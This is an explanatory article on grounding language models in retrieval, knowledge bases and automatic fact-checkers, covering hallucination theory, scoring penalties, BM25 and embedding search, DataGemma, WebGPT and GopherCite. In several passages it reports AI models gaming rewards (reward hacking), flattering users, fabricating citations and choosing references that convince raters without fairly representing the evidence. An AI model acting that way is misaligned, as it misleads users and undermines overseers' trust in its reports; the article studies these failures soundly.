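# Grounding language models in knowledge bases and automatic fact-checkers

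## What grounding is and why models need it

Grounding a language model means tying its output to an outside source that readers can inspect, such as a document, a database entry or a web page. Developers do this because language models write fluent text even when they lack the facts, and some of that text is false. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no support. Developers also use automatic fact-checkers, which are programs, usually language models themselves, that retrieve evidence and compare a model's statements with it.

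In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues give the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the letters came from.

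Outside knowledge could have prevented DeepSeek's invented answer at three points. Before the model wrote anything, the system around it could have searched for "PGGB" and given the model the pages it found along with the question, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). After the model drafted its answer, a checker could have pulled out the claim "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy", looked for evidence, found none, and sent the draft back. And during training, a checker could have scored the model's answers to many similar questions, making invented expansions less likely. Searching and checking take time on every question. Training is expensive but happens once and then affects every later answer, including those written without a search. However, it also builds the checker's mistakes into the model.

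### How a model is trained

Given a stretch of text, a language model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, on an enormous body of text so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. That is, training lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe the resulting base model as an initial chatbot that builds its output by applying this predictor repeatedly.

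Language models pick up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model can better predict how "The capital of France is" continues if its weights somehow encode Paris. The facts a model can state from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) contrast parametric models, which rely only on their weights, with tool-augmented ones, which can query a search engine or another outside source while answering. Parametric knowledge is fast and broad, but there is no record of which document each fact came from, so a reader has no source to inspect.

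Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The assistant then generates answers, and training adjusts its weights to favour those the reward model scores highly. The score measures what raters like, and raters cannot check everything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which human raters preferred answers that agreed with them and five deployed assistants correspondingly tended to flatter users.

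A computed reward replaces the preference model with a procedure. For mathematics the procedure can compare the final answer with a known solution; for facts it can retrieve documents and have a checker look for contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, train models this way and write the goal in its standard form: choose the model π that makes the average of

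r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. Here x is the prompt, y the model's answer and r the reward. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty matters because any reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. A model can find ways to raise the number without doing what the number was meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking, and the penalty makes it expensive to wander far in search of them.

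Chen and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers the PGGB question eight times, inventing an expansion six times and saying "I don't know" twice, and a checker gives 0 to each invention and 1 to each admission. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each admission has an advantage of about +1.7 and each invention about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the admissions more probable and those in the inventions less probable, within a limit on how much any one step can gain. If all eight answers are inventions, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour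 that the model already shows occasionally.

### True, supported, and really there

People often confuse three questions about an answer with a citation: whether the statement is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether that source exists. The answers to these questions can easily differ. If a web page wrongly expands PGGB as Perfect Guard Group Buy, an answer that repeats this and links to the page is fully supported but false. An answer that correctly gives Production Guild of Great Britain and links to a page that never mentions the guild is true but unsupported. A model can also attach an invented page title to either answer.

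*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026), a benchmark of 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, scores two kinds of grounding separately. An answer has reference grounding if the cited work exists and the model has described it correctly, and content grounding if the work contains what the answer attributes to it. One example is a claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct in every detail, but the cited paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the link works will miss such an error.

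Studies apply these distinctions differently when they define hallucination, which makes their hallucination rates hard to compare. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if either kind of grounding fails. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, regardless of citation. Yona and colleagues would reserve it for errors that a model states with confidence.

Neither automatic checkers nor people match an oracle, an ideal fact-checker whose verdict is always right. When two postgraduate students independently judged more than 120 claims from ten HALLUHARD answers, they agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The benchmark's automatic judge matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts but only 87.9% of content verdicts. The sample is small and covers only research questions, but the gap between the judge's two rates makes sense because finding a paper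 is easier than reading it properly.

A checker also depends on what it can retrieve. Chen and colleagues train against a checker that looks for contradictions between an answer and the retrieved documents, so a false statement passes if those documents don't address it. The opposite error occurred in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which used a judge that looked up citations on the live web. When its lookups deteriorated partway through the study, the judge began failing to confirm real works. Chen and colleagues accordingly call their reward a "proxy" for factual correctness.

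### Why models guess

The PGGB answers were specific and fluent, but wrong and made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation for how such errors arise and another for why they survive post-training.

The first part concerns pretraining. Imagine sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

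error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how much probability the model puts on the statements above the cutoff and how often they really occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So wherever no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a well-trained base model must generate errors, even if its training text contained none. In a simplified setting the bound becomes concrete: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them. Published papers also tend to get several mentions, so this bound does not account for invented references;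 the 2026 article suggests that a neural network is simply a poor way to store a list of titles.

The second part concerns how benchmarks grade answers. Most give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, which favours models that guess.

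Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the prompt. Pick a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, a slip; the 2026 article has 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at 75% the two choices are worth the same.

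The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them of any penalty. The last two columns below show the scores the formula gives for those answers.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
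| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini beats the other model, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If wrong answers are penalized more than slightly, o4-mini does much worse than the other model, and a program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both.

### Replies and tests in 2026

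Results so far are mixed on whether models adjust enough to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues included the penalty in their prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they were still answering far too often.

Smaller models did worse in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the value of t. Moon did not test frontier models, and the four in the earlier experiment did respond to t, so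 the finding may not apply to them. It does mean that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is considering how likely it is to be right.

It is harder to settle whether rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi compared base models with their post-trained descendants on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in base models generally. This seems to fit the incentive explanation, but ordinary obedience to a request for sources could produce the same numbers. Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be steepest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven". *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle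 (2026)*, a review, likewise lists "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis and describes an experiment that has yet to be done, which would train models under randomly assigned rewards and compare their errors and abstentions on the same questions.

A deeper objection is that the rule assumes a model can tell how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models on a rescaled version of the same scoring, points out that an incentive does not supply that knowledge. Yona and colleagues add that a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers. Abstention requires discrimination, usually measured as the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Published figures for factual questions mostly lie between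 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, with discrimination at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They would rather have the model give its doubtful answers and say that they are doubtful.

Grounding helps with this difficulty because it changes p or supplies an outside estimate of it. A retrieved page that spells out PGGB turns a hopeless guess into a near-certainty, and a checker can flag a weak claim that the model was confident enough to make. Models with search will still need to abstain sometimes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that some questions have no available answer however well a model searches. Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool must still judge its own knowledge to decide when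 to search and what to rely on when a page contradicts what it learned in training.

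## Connecting a model to a knowledge base or search engine

A knowledge base is any store of information that a model can query, such as a company's documents or a national statistics database. The web is also a knowledge base when a model can query it through a search engine. Most of these stores hold ordinary text, and a system has to find a few useful paragraphs among thousands or billions before the model can read them.

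### From documents to passages

Searching whole documents works poorly because a long page covers many subjects and only a few sentences may be relevant to the question. Developers therefore cut documents into overlapping passages. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for research agents that uses passages of up to 1,024 tokens and starts a new one every 768. Neighbouring passages share 256 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. Shorter passages would save space, but they can separate a sentence such as "It costs £200 a year" from the previous paragraph, where the organization is named, and the search then can't match the price to the right organization.

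The system then builds an index so it can search without rereading everything. For keyword search, it uses an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word and how often the word occurs in each. For search by meaning, it stores an embedding of each passage, a list of often about a thousand numbers computed by a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts that answer similar questions. Each entry also includes the document's identifier and the passage's position, so a reader can trace an answer to its source.

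BM25 is the standard keyword score. It grew out of research on search from the 1970s and 1980s. In the version that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) sets out, the score of passage d for a query with words 1, 2, … is the sum over those words of

ln(1 + (N − nᵢ + 0.5)/(nᵢ + 0.5)) × fᵢ / (fᵢ + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d|/L)).

N is the number of passages in the store, nᵢ is the number that contain word i, and fᵢ is how often that word occurs in passage d. |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The second factor rises with each repetition but never reaches 1, so a passage gains little by using a word twenty times. The constant k₁ (commonly 1.2) sets how quickly repetition loses its effect, and b (commonly 0.75) sets how much the score penalizes long passages. BM25 needs no training and works in many languages, and *BM25S*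 (2024) gives these as reasons it is still used.

Embedding search represents both the query and the documents as vectors. It scores each document by the inner product of its vector and the query's, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Since the documents' vectors already exist, the system only has to encode the query and look up its nearest neighbours.

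A reranker then compares the query with the best few hundred candidates more carefully. Some rerankers read the query and passage together, which is accurate but slow. Late-interaction models such as ColBERT keep one vector for every token and compute

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ),

where hᵢ is the vector of the query's i-th token and vⱼ that of the passage's j-th. That is, each query token finds its best match in the passage, and the score adds up those matches.

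### One query with numbers

Suppose someone searches a store of 1,000 passages, averaging 200 words, for "PGGB fee". "PGGB" occurs in two passages and "fee" in 100, so their weights are ln(400.4) = 5.99 and ln(9.96) = 2.30. Three passages compete:

| Passage | BM25 | Embedding | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| News item, 200 words: "PGGB" twice, no prices | 3.75 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Gym's price list, 100 words: "fee" five times | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
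| Guild's joining page, 400 words: "PGGB" once, price of an "annual subscription" | 1.93 | 0.96 | 1.8 |

The news item's BM25 score is 5.99 × 2/(2 + 1.2) = 3.75. The joining page is twice the average length, so its score is 5.99 × 1/(1 + 1.2 × 1.75) = 1.93. The joining page contains the answer but ranks last, below a gym page, because BM25 doesn't match "subscription" with "fee".

The other two columns use invented vectors. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for the film trade and one for prices. (The dimensions of real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) If the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the joining page is (0.8, 0.6), their inner product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The news item at (1, 0) scores 0.60, and the gym at (0, 1) scores 0.80. In the reranker, "PGGB" in the query matches the same word on the joining page with a score of 1.0, and "fee" matches "subscription" with a score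 of 0.8, for a total of 1.8. Each of the other passages has one match of 1.0 and one of 0.1, for a total of 1.1.

Many systems run both searches and merge the results before reranking. A common merging method uses only each passage's rank, because BM25 scores and inner products are on different scales.

### What goes into the prompt

The last step is to put the chosen passages and their identifiers into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to cite the passages. Everything added to the prompt takes up room that could hold other evidence. Vuong and colleagues retrieve 300 passages and keep the best ten, normally from ten different documents. They divide each passage into about 20 overlapping segments and show the model only the highest-scoring one. The reranker has already compared every token, so choosing the segment needs no further encoding. If a segment is too short to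 be useful, the model can request more of the surrounding text. Vuong and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than two other open systems on three benchmarks, with each of three models.

A cruder method is to show the model only the opening of each document. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, gave models the first 512 tokens of the top five search results. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document known to contain it. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could also open whole documents.

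### From one lookup to repeated searches

Retrieval-augmented generation got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their formulation treats the useful passage z as unknown and averages over the likely ones:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Here x is the question and y the answer. The retriever supplies p(z | x), the probability that passage z is the one to use, and the generator supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given that passage. The sum runs over the few passages the retriever ranks highest. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the generator together, so passages that made the right answer more likely got higher retrieval scores. Most later systems skip this joint training. They use a ready-made embedding model, search once with the user's question, and paste the results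 into the prompt of a general-purpose model.

As of 2026, the model often directs the search itself. It writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again, opens a document or answers. Searching again lets it use a name from the first results in its next query. The surrounding software, called a harness, runs each request and determines how much text the model receives.

Repeated searching helps greatly on hard questions. BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark of 830 such questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. People marked the documents that contain the evidence for each question, 6.1 on average. With an embedding retriever, GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question and answered 70.1% correctly, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, searched less than once per question on average and answered 10.4% correctly. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the marked evidence,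 it answered 83.3% correctly, so its main weakness was searching, which further training can improve.

Studies disagree about which kind of search an agent should have. In BrowseComp-Plus, every model did better with the largest embedding retriever than with BM25; GPT-5 scored only 55.9% with BM25, despite making slightly more searches. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found the reverse. They had agents answer 116 questions about long chat histories using either embedding search or grep, which finds exact strings and patterns. When results went straight into the prompt, grep did better with every combination of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points.

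Much of this is probably because people asking about an old conversation tend to reuse its words, while BrowseComp questions describe their subject indirectly. The grep result also depends on the setup. When Sen and colleagues wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, embedding search won in five of ten combinations, and one agent's accuracy with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one harness and 76.7% in another.

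### Databases and knowledge graphs

Some questions require a calculation rather than a retrieved passage. A company that wants its average order value for March, for example, needs a calculation over thousands of rows. A model can write the request in a query language such as SQL, which the database then executes exactly. The main risk is that the model mistranslates the question. If it picks the column for orders placed instead of orders paid, the database returns an exact average for the wrong set of orders.

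A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Production Guild of Great Britain, abbreviation, PGGB). Software can follow links from one triple to the next, so answering a question like "Where was the guild's founder born?" takes two lookups. The graph also gives each entity its own identifier, which distinguishes the guild from anything else called PGGB. Someone has to create these identifiers and match names from different sources to them.

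Data Commons, an open project by Google, applies this idea to public statistics. It combines figures from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and others into one graph of more than 2.5 trillion triples, according to *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper also presents two designs of DataGemma, a set of models that Google adapted from its open Gemma models to use this graph.

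### DataGemma's two designs

One design, which Google calls retrieval interleaved generation, checks figures while the model is writing. Next to each statistic, the model writes a plain-English question that the figure should answer. Software then breaks the question into a variable, a place and an operation such as ranking or comparison. It finds the variable by embedding search, the place by matching names, and the operation by fixed text patterns. The software puts these pieces into a template, such as "How many XX in YY", and turns the result into a database request. The reader sees the retrieved figure and its source alongside the model's own number.

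Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model write its questions to Data Commons in plain English because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their identifiers would be expensive. They needed only about 400 training examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, added the questions to existing answers, and people rewrote the bad questions.

On 101 test questions, Data Commons returned 366 figures for the 7-billion-parameter model and 114 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Evaluators judged 57.7% and 58.8% of these figures correct, respectively, compared with only 4.9% and 16.7% of the models' own numbers in the same cases. Despite this large improvement, about two in five of the returned figures were still wrong. Most often, the interface had returned a related statistic, frequently because the right one was missing. The comparison may also overstate the benefit,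 because Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their training made the models produce more statistics and made the smaller one more prone to invent them.

The paper's coverage numbers are somewhat inconsistent. According to its text, 23–24% of generated questions got a response, but its tables list 366 figures for 793 questions (46%) and 114 for 407 (28%). By either count, most figures went unchecked.

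The other design retrieves tables before the model writes its answer, as in ordinary RAG. For example, if a user asks whether US states with a lot of coal power also have high rates of lung disease, an adapted Gemma 2 model first writes simpler questions about each quantity. Data Commons returns tables for these questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answers the original question with the tables in its prompt. These prompts averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, because one comparison can include data for every US state or country over many years.

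Once the model had the tables, 98.6% of its 210 statistical claims were accurate with the smaller question-writer and 98.9% of 190 with the larger. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked these claims against the retrieved tables, so a claim that repeated an error in a table would still count as accurate. Evaluators accepted fewer of the conclusions the model drew from the numbers, 71.9% with the smaller question-writer and 76.4% with the larger, and rejected the rest as wrong or unsupported. In one answer, the model inferred from a median age of 35 that many young professionals and families lived in the area.

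Coverage was again low, with statistics from Data Commons in only 24% and 29% of the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own did worse, offering statistics in 9% of its answers and getting 39% of them right. Among the failures with the smaller question-writing model, 40% came from poor or incomplete questions and 38% from missing data. Writing better questions would therefore have helped about as much as adding more data.

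In September 2025, Google opened Data Commons to other models by launching a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Agents can use it without the special training that DataGemma needed. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* lists requests ranging from "What health data do you have for Africa?" to a report on income and diabetes in US counties. Developers first had to run the server themselves, but in February 2026 Google began hosting it as a free service (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). An agent can ask what data exists and rephrase a failed request, which should help with DataGemma's translation errors but can't supply missing data. MCP can also connect agents to company databases. *Powering the next generation of agents with Google Cloud databases* (Ganesh and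 Deshmukh, 2026) describes MCP access to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

### Choosing a source

| | Coverage | Freshness | Exactness | Upkeep | Fixing a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Very broad | Often current | The model must interpret prose | Little, but results change without notice | A link identifies the page; the developer can only block it |
| Own documents | Whatever the owner adds | As of the last indexing | The model must interpret prose | Re-index after each change | The owner can edit the document, but copies may remain |
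| Knowledge graph | Facts that fit its relations | As of the last update | Exact entities and links | Heavy: matching names, removing duplicates | One triple to correct, if it records its source |
| Database or statistical repository | Narrow and deep | Live, or as of the last release | Exact values, units and dates | Heavy: definitions and formats | One row to correct, or a request to the publisher |

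Structured stores are exact because people have already interpreted the data. The Data Commons team spent years collecting datasets, tracking down their assumptions and putting them into a common form. Coverage is still uneven, with over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still elsewhere. A developer whose users ask about districts in Kenya may do better with a search engine and the health ministry's reports, even though the model could misread them.

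An advantage of all four over parametric knowledge is that people can trace a wrong entry and correct it. A logged passage or row identifier shows where an error came from, and one correction affects every later answer that retrieves the entry. But a false or planted document also affects every answer that retrieves it until someone notices.

### What retrieval misses

The simplest failure is that the store doesn't contain the fact. Embedding search makes this hard to notice because it returns the nearest passages even when none of them helps. A developer can set a minimum score, but the right cutoff varies between queries. Keyword search gives a clearer signal. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* points out that an agent can check in advance whether a term occurs in the collection and in how many documents.

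Questions that need several documents are harder because no single passage resembles the whole question. Chen, Ma and colleagues used each full BrowseComp-Plus question as a single query and measured how much of the marked evidence the search returned. BM25 found 1.2% of it in the top five results and 4.7% in the top 100, while the best embedding model found 14.5% and 47.7%. GPT-5 found 79.0% by searching repeatedly with the same embedding model. Missing evidence lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search and 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence, with reasoning errors accounting for the remaining 6.5%.

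There is also a mathematical limit on embeddings. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs if some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n. They require each right document to outscore each wrong one by at least 2γ, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

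d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof counts how many queries fit in the space. Two queries that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, pairs need at least 12 dimensions and sets of ten at least 52.

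To see whether this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents are right each time. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The table shows the share of right documents found:

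| | Full set, top 2 | Full set, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

These scores are very poor for such easy questions, but the theorem doesn't explain them. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any language model, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair from the 46 documents. The single-vector models in the table have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions.

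Later work suggests that the problem lies in the query encoder. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed on 20 datasets, including LIMIT, and used the known answers to compute a good query vector for each question. These query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets, while trained query encoders rarely reached 50%. The computed vectors' high scores are perhaps unsurprising, given hundreds of dimensions and only a handful of right documents, and better training might narrow the gap. But the experiment shows that the stored vectors were seldom the obstacle. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, while a fine-tuned ColBERT-style model found 99.8%.

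The number of dimensions an embedding needs grows slowly with the size of the collection. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that, for answer sets of k documents in a collection of n, k · log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are both necessary and sufficient for the widest achievable gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. For small k, going from a million documents to a billion raises the number of dimensions by only about half. Large answer sets are more difficult. The widest possible gap shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so for sets of 100 documents it is about 0.1, and no number of dimensions can provide the 0.2 that Weller and colleagues assume in their examples. A query such as "all novels from 1849 or by George Sand" needs many documents, and a database filter suits it better than any embedding.

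Using several vectors per document is another way around the limit. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs tasks for which single vectors must grow exponentially while sets of vectors stay manageable. Rerankers also help. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents in one prompt, but a billion documents would not fit in a prompt.

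BM25's success on LIMIT depends on documents using the same words as the queries. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, leaving BM25 below most of the embedding models. This is a good reason to run both keyword and embedding search, since a user who asks about a "fee" may need a page that only mentions a "subscription".

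## Training a model to search and cite

A search tool is little use to a model that seldom searches, like Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus, or that misreports what it finds. Developers can use a reward to train a model to search and to report its findings accurately. In the early systems, people supplied the reward by rating answers together with their supporting quotations. More recently, researchers have computed the reward, most simply by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct answer.

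### Rating answers by their quotations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives the question and the visible part of a page, and outputs a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. Quoting saves the passage with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from the question and the saved passages.

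The passages help the raters as well as the reader. Most people can judge whether a passage supports a claim, but few can judge an arbitrary factual claim without researching it. Raters also agree with each other more often when they judge a claim against a passage. Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a rater saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and picked the better one. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

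About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training a reward model, which reads a question and a referenced answer and returns a score r. Training fits the scores so that

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point therefore means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The best version of WebGPT used this score without any reinforcement learning. It answered each question 64 times, in separate browsing sessions, and kept the answer with the highest score. Raters preferred these answers to the imitation model's ordinary ones 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. They also preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and, with references removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

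*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that narrowed the task to one claim and one quotation. The system passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged and reads the resulting pages. While the model is quoting, the software restricts it to text that appears word for word in the page, so it can't invent a quotation. Raters saw two answers with their quotations, marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and whether its quotation was enough to show that it was true, and then chose the answer they preferred. A reward model trained on 33,242 such pairs ranked up to 64 candidate answers per question.

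The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a dataset of short factual questions.

| | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

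The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain, but ranking clearly helped a lot. On Natural Questions, the best result came close to the 83.5% that raters gave to the dataset's own answers and evidence. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the candidate answers more alike, so ranking had less variety to choose from. Ranking also requires the model to write up to 64 answers to every question.

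GopherCite always attempts an answer, but the software can replace it with "I don't know" when the reward model's score is below a cutoff. When the cutoff let through answers to 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. This worked better than a cutoff on the probability the model gave to its own answer. However, the cutoff also discards many good answers. Out of 100 Natural Questions, the system gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones without the cutoff, and about 63 good and 7 bad with it, so the cutoff removes about 17 good answers along with 13 bad ones.

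### What a quotation leaves out

So human raters can teach a model to find passages that support its answers, but the model chooses the passages. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quotation can't tell that the replications failed. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, because it was given the quotation without the rest of the page to match what the raters saw. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure also rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence.

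A model can quote a source accurately and still give a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative, about the same as for the original model without search. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Part of the problem is that people rarely publish pages denying that Red Bull gives you wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer. WebGPT reached 54% on the same benchmark, perhaps because its raters were told to favour trustworthy sources, though it too sometimes quoted very poor ones.

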